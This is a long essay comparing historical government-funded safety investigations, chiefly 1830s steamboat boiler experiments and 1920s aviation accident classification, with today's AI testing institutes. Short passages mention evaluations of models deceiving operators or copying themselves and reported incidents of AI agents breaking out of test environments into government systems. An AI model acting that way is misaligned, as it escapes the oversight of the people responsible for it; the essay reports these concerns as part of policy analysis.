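# Government-commissioned technical investigations before safety regulation, and what they suggest for AI safety institutes

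## What these investigations are, and what AI institutes do

Governments have sometimes paid scientists and engineers to find out why a technology fails before writing binding safety rules for it. In the 1830s the US Treasury paid for research on boiler explosions on river steamboats. In the twentieth century officials ordered or funded studies of aircraft accidents, car crashes and nuclear reactors. Since 2023 several governments have set up institutes that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI), again mostly without binding rules in place. Both the earlier investigations and the AI institutes raise the question of whether a government can learn why a technology fails, and regulate on that knowledge, before a disaster forces it to.

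The steamboats give some reason for doubt, because the investigation into their boilers came before regulation but still followed a disaster. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the early debates in Congress as a series of reactions to spectacular explosions. The boiler research followed one of these explosions, which destroyed the steamboat Helen McGregor near Memphis in 1830 and killed some 60 people. The House of Representatives then told the Treasury Secretary to look into the causes.

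A commissioned investigation is a technical inquiry into the causes of failure. A government pays for it or orders it, but the investigators do not write the rules. The boiler research fits this definition well because the Treasury supplied the money, the Franklin Institute of Philadelphia (a young society for the mechanical arts and applied science) did the experiments, and Congress decided what the law should be.

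A regulator, by contrast, sets rules and enforces them. It is useful to keep investigators separate from regulators because bad rules or lax enforcement may be part of what went wrong. For this reason, the US Congress took the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, out of the Department of Transportation in 1974. The board determines a "probable cause", a formal finding of what most likely led to the accident, and issues safety recommendations, which a regulator or company may decline. According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, recipients have carried out 82 percent of the more than 12,700 recommendations that the board has closed. That figure leaves out recommendations that are still open, but it suggests that advice without legal force can still change practice.

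A court's job is to assign blame. In the steamboat era, many people blamed boiler explosions on negligent or drunken engineers. Such a finding might be enough for a court, but an investigator would also want to know what happened to the water and the metal when the boiler burst, and whether it would have burst even with a careful, sober engineer.

Finally, an evaluation tests a product that has not failed, so there is no failure to explain. The tester chooses the conditions, observes how the product behaves, and may well find a weakness. Most of what AI institutes do is evaluation, so the comparison with the older investigations is imperfect.

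### Four steps from inquiry to safety

Making people safer after an explosion requires someone to find the cause, make it known, turn it into a rule that can be checked, and enforce the rule. The effort to make steamboat boilers safer slowly went through all four steps.

The Franklin Institute's team investigated the causes of boiler explosions from 1831 to 1836, and its experiments disproved the popular belief that water inside a boiler broke down into explosive hydrogen. Few of the people who ran the boats knew of the report, which had a print run of only 500 copies outside the Institute's own journal. Congress did not set a rule that an inspector could check until 1852, when it required steam gauges. Enforcement also began with the 1852 Act, which set up a Steam Boat Inspection Service (Bernhardt 2008, *The Practical Engineers’ Rebellion*). An 1838 law had created an inspection system,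 but Langlois and colleagues call it "rather toothless".

Sixteen years passed between the end of the experiments and the second law, so success at the first step did not guarantee success at the others. But the first two steps can be worth something without the last two. Langlois and colleagues suggest that the federal government may have done more for boiler safety by paying for research and spreading the results than by regulating. If they are right, that is encouraging for an institute that can only investigate and publish.

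For cars, a single US agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, now handles most of the path from testing to regulation. It crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, analyses what happens to the dummies, publishes the data and sets national standards. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, contrasts this with AI, where models are also tested but the testing depends on voluntary agreements with the companies.

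### Kinds of evidence

Investigators have relied on different kinds of evidence for different technologies, partly because they can blow up a boiler in a quarry, but destructive tests of nuclear reactors are much less practical.

A laboratory experiment lets investigators change one condition at a time and see which change produces the failure. It is the most direct way to establish a cause or rule out a mistaken theory, but it only covers conditions that somebody thought to reproduce. An accident report works backwards from a single event, using wreckage, records and witnesses. It can show how several faults combined in real use, but not how common that combination is.

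Injury records from many accidents can show which parts of a machine hurt people and how often. Crash tests then repeat the impact under controlled conditions so that engineers can compare designs. Calculation suits systems that seldom fail, since there are few accidents to study. The main method, probabilistic risk assessment, estimates how often a whole system will fail by combining the failure rates of its parts. It can rank dangers before any of them has happened, if the analysts have thought of the important ways the system could fail and have reasonable failure rates for the parts.

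Outcome statistics are used later, to judge whether people became safer. This requires measuring how much people used the technology as well as counting deaths. Passenger travel on the western rivers rose from about 31 million miles in 1825 to more than 1.9 billion in 1860, so a raw death toll over those years would be a poor measure of how dangerous a trip was. Langlois and colleagues therefore count explosions and deaths per million person-miles. Even with a good rate, researchers need further work to tell whether a rule caused an improvement or was introduced while one was already under way.

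The evidence on AI so far comes mainly from model tests and incident reports. Knowing what the testers are given to examine helps explain what these tests can measure.

### Frontier models and AI agents

An AI model is a computer program that developers train instead of writing by hand. Learning algorithms find patterns in very large amounts of data, and the model uses those patterns in place of rules written by a programmer. This makes its failures harder to trace than a boiler explosion, after which a boilermaker might find the plate that gave way. A model's developer usually cannot point to a line of code that produced a bad answer.

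A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, so the set of frontier models changes from year to year. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) acknowledges that people dispute the term and uses it for the cutting edge of the technology. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that frontier models can serve many purposes. EU law has a broader category, "general-purpose AI models", which Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes as the versatile systems behind many tools and services.

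This versatility makes models hard to test. A boiler has one job, and an inspector can list the main ways it might go wrong. A model that helps a chemistry student may also help someone who wants to make a poison. Nobody can test every way people might use a model, so the results cover only the uses that testers choose.

An AI agent is a model that software connects to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, so that it can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A person decides what to do with the text an ordinary chatbot produces, but an agent takes actions itself, so its mistakes can do damage before anyone has checked them. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee mentions recent incidents in which agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems.

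### The institutes

An AI evaluation institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate. Britain's was the first. It opened as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, and is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a temporary body that the government had announced in April 2023 and backed with £100 million.

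Ministers gave the new institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The UK government had two main arguments for doing this work inside the state. First, the companies that made the leading models were running most of the evaluations themselves, and no outsider could verify the results. Second, some tests require very sensitive national security knowledge that companies do not have.

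The institute began with three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. Its first evaluations were to cover four areas. One was "dual-use" capabilities, which can be used for good or harm, such as skill in chemistry or in finding flaws in software. Another was harm to society, such as through manipulation or bias. The other two were how well a system's safeguards withstand attack, and whether a model has abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

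The UK government hoped the results of the institute's evaluations would help companies and governments make better decisions and give early warning of the worst risks. It said that the institute is not a regulator, does not declare any system "safe" and is not responsible for release decisions, and that its evaluations are not pass/fail tests. It also acknowledged that evaluations might miss the full extent of a model's abilities, or fail to establish that safeguards work. Today the AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within a government department, with more than 100 technical staff.

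The American counterpart dates from the same autumn. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* reported at the time that, after an executive order on AI, the White House had announced an institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The institute has changed its name twice since. In June 2025 NIST (2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick planned to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick had already made clear the limits of its role in a speech that May, saying "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

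The second change came in autumn 2026, when the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its subject is still AI. In September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which the order defines using the existing legal definition of AI (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

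The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign AI systems and helps industry write voluntary standards. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official page, also lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments, which is advocacy and an odd duty for a body that tests AI systems. The centre's budget is small, at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News.

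A recent test from the American centre shows what an evaluation involves. Scale AI, working with the centre, wrote 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and put them to about 30 frontier models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the models generally got about half of the questions right and the best got about two thirds. They usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might have a harmful use. This is useful to know, and the test found it without anyone being poisoned. But the test measured what the models do, not why a model would recognise a risk and answer anyway. That second question is closer to the one the Franklin Institute faced.

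### The international network

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its mission statement (2024) describes the members as technical organisations that help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest solutions.

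A year later, at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the group's changing priorities and the pace of AI development. The British institute, the American centre and the network have now all dropped the word "safety" from their names, although they still work on testing.

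The network's first guidance on good practice followed in July 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it mostly covers how to decide what a test is for, how to make results from different testers comparable, and how to draw out a model's best performance. The last matters because a poor test can make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. Common methods should make the institutes' findings more reliable, but the guidance does not require any company to act on those findings.

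Most of the institutes, then, can attempt the first two of the four steps but must leave rules and enforcement to other bodies. Even the first step depends on developers' cooperation. UK AISI, for example, has no legal power to make a company hand over a model for testing, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

The clearest exception is the European Commission, which belongs to the network and is also a regulator. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models for evaluation and require companies to reduce risks. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

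## Laboratory experiments: the Franklin Institute and exploding boilers

The Franklin Institute's boiler research is a useful first case because the path from experiment to law is fairly well documented. The experiments influenced only some parts of the 1838 and 1852 laws.

### How the inquiry began

Congress first considered boiler explosions in 1824, after the steamboat Aetna blew up in New York harbour and killed 13 people. The House discussed refusing navigation papers to any boat that ran on high-pressure steam. A bill got out of committee but died. The session was nearly over and, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, members had almost no information about engines or boilers.

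Philadelphia's city council had faced the same lack of knowledge. It appointed a panel of scientists and engineers (in 1817 according to Invention & Technology, in 1824 according to Bernhardt), but the panel could not work out why boilers exploded. The panel still recommended that each boiler have two safety valves, which let steam out when the pressure gets too high, and that one of them be locked to prevent tampering. It also recommended testing boilers under pressure, as gunmakers tested barrels. The state legislature ignored the advice. The federal law of 1852 included both precautions, so they did not originate in the experiments that came in between.

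In 1827 the Franklin Institute offered a silver medal to anyone who could make boilers less likely to explode, but nobody won it. In May 1830 William Keating, a chemistry professor, asked the Institute's board to look into the explosions, and the board appointed a committee of 17. The members included chemists, an engine builder, the superintendent of the city's steam-powered waterworks and Matthias Baldwin, later a leading maker of locomotives. The Institute had just finished a costly series of experiments on water power, and the committee doubted that donors would pay for another, so it sent out questionnaires instead.

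The House's order to the Treasury, prompted by the Helen McGregor explosion, also came in May. Bernhardt counts 40 deaths in that explosion, while Langlois and colleagues give about 60. The Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, did not know about the Institute's committee and hired two investigators of his own, one for the Atlantic coast and one for the Mississippi valley. Steamboat owners and officers refused to help them, saying that explosions were none of the government's business.

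Customs officers did little better. Between 1830 and 1832 they sent circulars to steamboat owners, captains and crews, asking about accidents and engines. One officer, Charles Kinsey, tried repeatedly in 1831 to visit a steamboat in New York harbour, but the captain was absent or indisposed each time. Bernhardt reports that steamboatmen saw official questions as the first step towards restrictions, and many of the circulars came back incomplete. The survey did not establish how often boilers failed, or why, but it did produce some detailed letters from engineers and inventors, whose theories gave the Institute plenty to test.

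In late August 1830 Ingham read about the Institute's committee in a newspaper and wrote to suggest that they work together, mentioning that he had money to spend. Alexander Dallas Bache, a physicist and chemist in his twenties who served on the committee, proposed a list of experiments and estimated that they would cost about $1,500. Ingham told him to go ahead. Langlois and colleagues note that historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. The testing took almost seven years, so the final cost may have been higher than Bache's estimate.

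The money also made the boat owners' refusal matter less, because the Institute could now build and burst its own boilers without anyone's permission. AI institutes can test without permission only on models that anyone may download.

### How low water weakens a boiler

A typical river boiler was a wrought-iron cylinder about 30 feet long, with walls a quarter of an inch thick and a fire at one end. Two wide tubes, called flues, carried hot gas from the fire through the water inside the boiler. A steamboat might have up to seven or eight of these boilers side by side.

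The water protected the flues as well as making the steam. Iron with boiling water on one side stays close to the water's temperature, even with very hot gas on the other side. Once the water level falls below the top of a flue, the exposed iron has only steam against it, and steam carries heat away much less effectively. The iron can then get red hot and lose much of its strength. The boiler's normal working pressure may be enough to crush the weakened flue, releasing scalding water and steam over anyone standing nearby.

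River steamboats had very little margin against low water. The water usually stood only an inch above the flues, compared with six or seven inches in low-pressure boilers and about 14 inches in a locomotive. The boat's engine drove the pump that supplied water, so the pump stopped whenever the boat stopped, while the fire kept boiling the water away. If passengers or livestock crowded to one side, the boat tipped and water ran through a connecting pipe from the higher boilers to the lower ones, leaving the flues in the higher ones dry. Langlois and colleagues point out that most explosions happened at or near docks, as one would expect if low water was a common cause. In the years before 1852, many boats adopted a separate "doctor" pump, which could supply water while the engine was stopped.

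A safety valve was little help against this danger. It opens when the pressure is too high, but a red-hot flue may give way at normal pressure. Bache concluded that boilers needed a device that responded to heat.

Most scientists and engineers agreed that low water was the main hazard. They disagreed about how it led to an explosion, which mattered to an engineer who found the water low. If hot iron turned incoming water into steam faster than the safety valve could release it, pumping in more water could be fatal. James Renwick, a professor at Columbia College in New York, thought that even opening the valve could cause an explosion, because the sudden drop in pressure would make the water foam up against the hot metal.

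### Testing the rival theories

The committee divided the work between two groups. One studied steam and boilers, and Bache did most of its experiments himself. The other, under the chemist Walter Johnson, studied the strength of boiler metals. In its report, quoted by Bernhardt, the committee said one of its aims was to turn "the minds of ingenious men away from false hypotheses".

For the steam experiments the committee built two small boilers. One was a cylinder 14 inches long and 8 inches across, with brass ends and glass walls that let the experimenters watch the water and steam. The other was made of iron, a foot across and three feet long, and sat in a brick furnace. Both had thermometers for the water and the steam, and a gauge whose reading the experimenters could compare with the true water level. The committee also set up full-sized boilers in an abandoned quarry outside Philadelphia,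 where it could safely blow them up.

Supporters of the hydrogen theory thought that water broke down when it touched red-hot iron, releasing hydrogen that collected in the boiler until it caught fire. Some witnesses had reported a blue flame just before an explosion. But the committee concluded that the water in an overheated boiler did not break down.

The conclusion soon reached Britain, where Timperley, Cubitt and colleagues cited it in *On the Explosion of One of the Boilers* (1838) when discussing a steam packet that had blown up at Hull. They also objected that if hot iron did break water down, the iron would absorb some of the oxygen, leaving gas in the wrong proportions to explode. The gas theory still had some appeal for engineers because the explosions seemed too violent for steam pressure alone.

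The second theory held that water injected into an overheated boiler would flash into steam and raise the pressure enough to burst it. When the committee injected water into a boiler full of very hot steam, the pressure fell, and it fell further when they added more water. The evaporating water probably took heat from the steam, and cooler steam exerts less pressure.

The injection tests seem to have disproved only part of the flash theory, although Langlois and colleagues and Invention & Technology both treat them as the end of it. Water that lands on a mass of red-hot iron can absorb far more heat than water injected into steam, and some of Johnson's work suggests that the danger was real. He plunged pieces of hot iron into water and measured how much steam they made. Nine pounds of red-hot iron produced about one pound of steam. From such measurements he calculated that water flowing back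 over the hot flues of a typical boiler could raise the pressure to 906 pounds per square inch (psi), several times what steamboats carried. He based this figure on samples and did not measure it in a boiler.

The third theory came from western steamboat men, who believed that boilers exploded only when the pressure rose suddenly. By this theory, a boiler whose pressure rose slowly should survive, or at worst spring a leak. The experimenters gradually fed steam into a boiler in the quarry until it exploded. According to Bernhardt, the quarry tests also showed that a boiler could burst with plenty of water in it. A boiler would explode once the pressure exceeded the strength of the iron, without any special mechanism.

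The quarry tests showed that a slow rise in pressure was enough to cause an explosion, but not how many of the explosions on the rivers had happened that way. Some practical men also remained unconvinced. In 1838 an engineer named Charles Hinman disputed the claim of three learned men that a set of boilers had burst under slowly rising pressure with enough water inside. Hinman thought the water had foamed and misled the engineer tending them about how much there was, and a laboratory test could not settle what had been inside those boilers before they blew up.

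### Alloys, gauges and iron plate

The committee also tested boiler safety equipment. It gave most attention to fusible alloys, mixtures of metals that melt at a fairly low temperature. French rules already required boilers to have plates of tin and lead alloy. Each plate covered a small hole and was supposed to melt if the boiler got too hot, letting the steam out.

Bache ran 13 experiments on these plates and found a serious fault. Some gave way only at temperatures well above the point at which the alloy should have been liquid. The steam pressure was squeezing out the part of the alloy that melted first. The remainder had a higher melting point and blocked the hole like packed sand. Thicker plugs had the same problem. Bache solved it by putting the alloy in a closed metal tube, so that the boiler's heat could reach it but the pressure could not. Tests in an open crucible alone would have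 missed the fault, because it appeared only under pressure.

Water gauges were another weak point. Engineers usually relied on test cocks, taps set at different heights on the boiler. If water came out of a tap, the engineer assumed the water inside reached at least that height. Hinman's argument suggests that foam could make this test misleading. The committee judged test cocks inadequate years before there was a good replacement. A glass tube would have shown the level directly, but the glass clouded in steam. Langlois and colleagues report that glass gauges became practical only around 1850, after makers developed a glass free of alkali.

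Johnson's group tested wrought iron, cast iron, cast steel and copper at high temperatures. Nobody in America had done such research before, so he designed much of the equipment himself. The Institute still owns his testing machine, which Invention & Technology reports may be the oldest in the world. Separate tests on overheated boilers showed that repeated heating and cooling weakened metal that had no water against it. This supported the low-water explanation without invoking exploding gas.

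The work on metals was less dramatic than the quarry explosions but possibly more useful. Poor iron was common, and some makers put false quality stamps on their plates. A builder who knows the real strength of a plate can estimate the pressure at which a boiler will burst and leave a margin below it. That margin helps whether the danger comes from a careless engineer, a stuck valve or something nobody has thought of. Bernhardt notes that some of the shrewder engineers and observers of the 1830s had already reached the same view. William Redfield, a steam navigation agent, wanted stronger boilers and qualified engineers, and was less interested in finding a single cause of explosions.

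### From the report to the 1838 Act

In 1836 the Franklin Institute printed the first part of its report, 84 pages on the experiments it had done for the Treasury. The Treasury sent the findings to Congress the same year in its *Letter from the Secretary of the Treasury*. The report on metals followed in 1837.

Besides reporting its results, the Institute gave Congress recommendations that were close to a draft law. It proposed a system for inspecting and certifying boilers, with penalties for people who broke the rules or ran boilers improperly. It also proposed minimum standards for safety devices, operating procedures and engineers' qualifications.

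Congress was not much interested at first. The Senate passed a steamboat bill in January 1838, at President Van Buren's urging, but the House did not. On 25 April, the steamboat Moselle blew up near Cincinnati just after picking up a group of immigrants. Langlois and colleagues count 151 dead. Invention & Technology estimates that more than 300 people were on board and that 117 survived, which would mean over 180 deaths. The House then passed the bill, which became the Steamboat Act of 1838. The experiments had been complete for some time, so the disaster apparently prompted the House to act.

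The Act required two boiler inspections a year but gave inspectors no criteria for them. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, and the boat owners paid them $5 for each inspection. These fees were an inspector's only pay for the work, so he had good reason to rush inspections and please the owners. Many inspections were careless and some were fraudulent. Even an honest inspector could learn little by looking at a boiler from the outside, because the weakness might be in the iron itself.

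Congress otherwise relied on penalties. A crew member whose negligence killed someone could be charged with manslaughter. In a lawsuit, the explosion itself counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. But few people sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing. The Institute's proposals had included both inspection and penalties, but these were of limited use without technical standards that an inspector could apply.

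By March 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce was considering whether the law needed amending. Its report set out a common argument against regulation, that owners could be expected to look after safety without being told to.

### From the 1838 Act to the 1852 Act

The debate over a better law showed how little the Institute's findings had spread. One reason was the small print run of 500, and another was the difficult writing. In 1843 a group of engineers complained that scientific writers made the subject seem "vague, unaccountable, and mysterious". Bernhardt agrees that the Institute's reports were hard to read, and says the final one reads like an extended laboratory report.

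In 1848 the Commissioner of Patents, Edmund Burke, prepared a new report on boiler explosions for the Senate. It included long extracts from the Institute's study, and the government printed 10,000 copies in 1849, twenty times the original run. Langlois and colleagues see 1849 as a possible turning point in public understanding of steam. This is plausible, though we can't infer from the print run how many engineers read the report. The findings still took 13 years and a second government report to circulate widely.

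Meanwhile, engineers on the western rivers were campaigning for reform. They objected to untrained men taking their jobs at lower wages, and in the early 1840s a group in Cincinnati proposed that boards of qualified engineers examine anyone who wanted to run a steamboat's engines. Thomas Haldeman, a steamboat captain and engineer, had written in 1830 that barely one engineer in twenty could do the calculations for a safety valve. In 1850 Congress invited western engineers to help revise the law. Their motives were partly financial, since fewer licensed engineers would mean better pay, but they knew far more than Congress about how people ran boilers.

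The resulting Act of 1852 required inspectors to give each boiler a hydrostatic test once a year, filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so it stores little energy, and a boiler that fails the test will usually leak or tear instead of exploding. Inspectors could run the test without a theory of why boilers explode. The test could not show whether a flue would run dry on the next trip, so the Act also required an adequate supply of water.

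Other provisions required makers to use iron plate stamped according to its quality, and boilers to have safety valves, one of them in a locked case. Inspectors could license engineers and pilots, and could order changes to a boat at any time. The government, rather than the owners, now paid for the inspections. In one concession to owners, an explosion no longer counted in itself as evidence of negligence.

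Sources disagree about the highest working pressure the Act allowed. Langlois and colleagues give 110 psi and Bernhardt gives 150. This matters because boats on the western rivers commonly ran at 175 to 200 psi. A boiler rated at 110 psi would be tested at only 165 psi, below that range, while one rated at 150 psi would be tested at 225 psi, above it. In practice, inspectors were satisfied if they could keep boats to 170 psi, which was higher than either reported limit.

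It is difficult to say how much of the 1852 Act came from the Institute. The rules on stamped plate and water supply fit its findings well, and it had called for qualified engineers and proper inspection. But the pressure test and the locked valve were older French practices that the Philadelphia panel had recommended before the experiments began, and engineers themselves strongly supported licensing. The laboratory probably contributed most by ruling out bad explanations and showing how much depended on the quality of the iron. Explosions became less common after 1852, although they had already been declining for years.

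### The Evans safety guard

The laboratory's most direct product was the Evans Patent Safety Guard, a device that engineers hated. It was supposed to release steam automatically when a boiler got too hot, whatever the engineer was doing. Bernhardt infers from the experiments Bache's committee chose that it was working towards such a device from about 1831, though the committee never said so. The heavy emphasis on alloys supports this reading, but the quarry explosions and the tests of iron would have been worth doing even without that aim.

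Bache designed the first version in 1831, combining a fusible plate with a safety valve. The following year Cadwallader Evans, an inventor whose father had pioneered the high-pressure steam engine, published a sketch of a better one in the Institute's journal. Evans wanted to save the cost and trouble of replacing the alloy, so he put it in a cup where it would not be lost when it melted. Bache saw that the cup would also keep steam pressure off the alloy, which would solve the problem he had found with the French plates. The committee recommended the design in 1836.

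Evans finished the last version of his guard in 1850. A cup of alloy rested on one of the flues, with the foot of a metal stem set in the solid alloy. If the flue overheated, the alloy melted and the stem turned, releasing a weight that opened a valve and let out the steam. Once the alloy had hardened, the engineer could reset the guard.

Evans had been selling earlier versions of the guard at the Pittsburgh wharves since about 1840, without much success. The best model cost $75, but most buyers chose a $20 model that only sounded an alarm. Many engineers called the guard a nuisance, and some tied it down.

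The 1852 Act contained a technical provision on fusible alloy that the Treasury used to promote Evans's guard, though the Act did not require the guard by name. By 1855 the Treasury had put guards on hundreds of steamboats. Evans had written in 1850 that he did not want any law to force people to use his invention. But in 1854 he asked the government to insist that fusible alloy be protected from steam pressure, which would have left his guard with little competition.

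Evans died later in 1854, and his widow Jane took over the business. The Treasury defended the guard through the rest of the decade and, in 1859, had an engineer prosecuted in federal court for interfering with one. The engineers remained unconvinced, and by the early 1860s the inspectors had quietly stopped insisting on the guard.

Bernhardt explains this as a conflict between two kinds of expertise. Scientists and Treasury officials trusted a device based on the theory of heat and wanted protection against careless engineers. The engineers trusted their own experience and resented a machine that took control away from them. They were also used to governing their profession through their own associations, and now had to answer to a large government department. Bernhardt's account, based on more than 800 pages of Treasury records, mostly letters, explains why the argument became so bitter,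 but the engineers may simply have been right about the guard.

There is good evidence that the device was faulty. Each time the alloy melted, some of it oxidised and left a residue in the bottom of the cup. In early versions this could stop the moving part from travelling far enough to set off the alarm. Evans said the rotating stem had cured the problem, but engineers went on complaining, now mainly that the guard went off at too low a temperature. The Treasury hired the chemist James Booth to work on the alloy in 1854, and its officials even tried to steal Evans's secret formula so that they could improve it. They would probably not have done this if the alloy had been reliable, so the engineers' complaints were probably not just excuses.

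Evans also had evidence that the guard worked. Scientists and engineers in Pittsburgh had checked the alloy's melting point on 12 steamboats, a Navy board and a Princeton professor had tested the guard, and all of them reported success. But these reports come from a booklet that Evans wrote to promote the device, and a successful test is weak evidence of how the alloy would behave after months of melting and hardening on a working boat.

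The case of the steamboat West Wind shows how hard it was to judge the guard from experience. On a trip up the Mississippi in 1842, the boat's guard went off four or five times. The engineer reset it each time, then lost patience and fastened it down, and a flue collapsed. Supporters of the guard blamed the engineer, and they were right if the flue had been overheating all along. But the early alarms may have been false, with the real danger arising only after he fastened the guard down. Either way, engineers are likely to tie down a device that goes off so often, and a good design has to allow for that.

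Engineers had another reason to dislike a guard that released steam without warning. They needed bursts of power to get through strong currents and avoid obstacles, and a boat that lost its steam at the wrong moment could be wrecked. Bache had written in 1831 that a sudden loss of steam might be nearly as dangerous as an explosion.

The Treasury's handling of the guard made these problems harder to solve. It introduced the device widely before it had a dependable alloy. Engineers' complaints were the best available information about how the guard behaved in service, but officials tended to dismiss them as resistance to supervision. Some engineers disabled the guards, which gave officials grounds for suspicion and made it impossible to tell how well the device would have worked if left alone.

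The engineers supported other safety rules. They had helped to write the 1852 Act, and many of the new inspectors came from their ranks. They may still have judged the guard unfairly, because licensing raised their status and the guard implied that they could not be trusted. But they accepted the hydrostatic test, which could also leave an owner without a boiler. The test required any boiler to withstand a set pressure and let the builder decide how to achieve this. By contrast, the guard committed the Treasury to one inventor's mechanism, and the Treasury had no alternative to offer when the alloy proved unreliable.

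## Investigations of single accidents: the early aviation boards

An accident board has to start with a failure that nobody planned or measured, whereas the Franklin Institute's committee could burst boilers on purpose to study how they failed. The board's investigators use wreckage, records and witness accounts to work out the order of events and rule out explanations that do not fit, sometimes after testing parts of the wreck. The board then settles on a probable cause and makes recommendations.

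Studying one crash this closely can reveal something that a table of a thousand crashes would miss, because a table includes only the categories somebody thought to record. If metal cracks at the corner of a window, for example, the table may list only "structural failure".

Britain began investigating individual aviation accidents in 1912, when the Royal Aero Club, a private body that certified pilots, set up a committee on accidents. In its first report, the committee mainly blamed the pilot for a monoplane crash that May at Brooklands in Surrey, which killed both people on board. In 1915 the War Office appointed the first official investigator, George Cockburn, as inspector of accidents for the Royal Flying Corps. He answered to the War Office's head of military aeronautics, so he was independent of the squadrons but not of the department that ran them.

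In the United States, civil aviation got its accident investigators and its safety rules at the same time. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the Department of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft, set up airways, make and enforce safety rules, and investigate accidents. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Accident Investigation*, a single office, the Aeronautics Branch under William MacCracken, did all of this. Its inquiries were therefore not strictly commissioned investigations, and unlike the boiler experiments, they did not come before regulation.

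One clear advantage of combining the two jobs was speed. In January 1930 a Maddux airliner crashed in California, killing 16 people. By mid-February the Branch had a new rule requiring pilots of passenger planes to land if conditions forced them below 500 feet. The steamboat boiler experiments had taken 16 years to lead to a rule that an inspector could check.

### NACA Report 308

By 1928 the Army, the Navy and the Commerce Department were all analysing crashes, but each classified them differently, so nobody could reliably compare or combine the figures. In February the three departments' assistant secretaries for aeronautics asked the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the government's aviation research body and a forerunner of NASA, for a common method. NACA formed a special committee with members from all three departments. The committee met 16 times between March and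 July and produced NACA Report 308, *Aircraft Accidents* (1928).

The committee defined an accident as an event during an aircraft's operation that injured or killed someone or markedly damaged the aircraft. A collision between two aircraft counted as one accident. An investigator then described each accident in several ways.

The nature of the accident came first and had 13 classes, including collisions in full flight, tail spins with and without engine failure, forced landings, take-off accidents and fires in the air. The committee used "tail spin" for any crash that followed when an aircraft lost flying speed and went out of control.

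The committee then classified the results of each accident. It graded the injuries of each person on board, starting with the pilot, as A for death within 90 days, B for serious injury, C for minor injury and D for none. It rated damage to the aircraft on a separate scale, from total loss to no damage. The committee also added a class for equipment failures that had not caused an accident, such as an engine failure followed by a safe landing. It called these "potential accidents", an early example of what investigators now call near misses.

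The investigator then assigned immediate causes under four headings. "Personnel" covered mistakes by the people operating the aircraft, and divided pilots' errors into poor judgment, poor technique, disobedience, carelessness and other errors. "Matériel" covered failures of the engine, structure or instruments, and bad handling qualities. "Miscellaneous" covered weather, darkness and airfield conditions that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The fourth heading was for doubtful cases.

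The committee admitted that the line between personnel and matériel was somewhat arbitrary, because every defect in a machine ultimately results from someone's mistake in designing, making or maintaining it. It counted only operating staff as personnel because it wanted to draw attention to defective equipment.

Finally, the investigator looked for underlying causes. A pilot's error might come from inexperience, illness or a slow reaction. An equipment failure might come from faulty instructions, inspection, materials or design. The form listed immediate causes down the side and underlying causes across the top, so that one entry could record both. It had no separate category for a bad safety rule or a faulty radio beacon, either of which could have been the government's fault.

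If an accident had several causes, the investigator gave each a percentage. The committee illustrated this with an invented case. A pilot, John Doe, is flying a seaplane at 200 feet over a point of land between a bay and the open sea when the engine stops. He could land into the wind on the sea or across the wind in the bay. He starts towards the sea, changes his mind at 100 feet and turns back towards the bay. In the turn he holds the nose too high, and the seaplane stalls and spins into the ground. Doe is seriously injured, his passenger dies and the seaplane is a total loss. The engine had stopped because a gear in the ignition system lost its teeth, a failure that began at a visible crack.

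This accident is classified as a tail spin following engine failure. The injuries are coded "BA", for a seriously injured pilot and a dead passenger, and the damage is class A. The committee divided the causes as follows.

| Share | Immediate cause | Underlying cause |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Pilot's poor technique | Temporary poor reaction |
| 35% | Pilot's error of judgment | Temporary poor reaction |
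| 25% | Failure of the ignition system | Faulty inspection at the factory |

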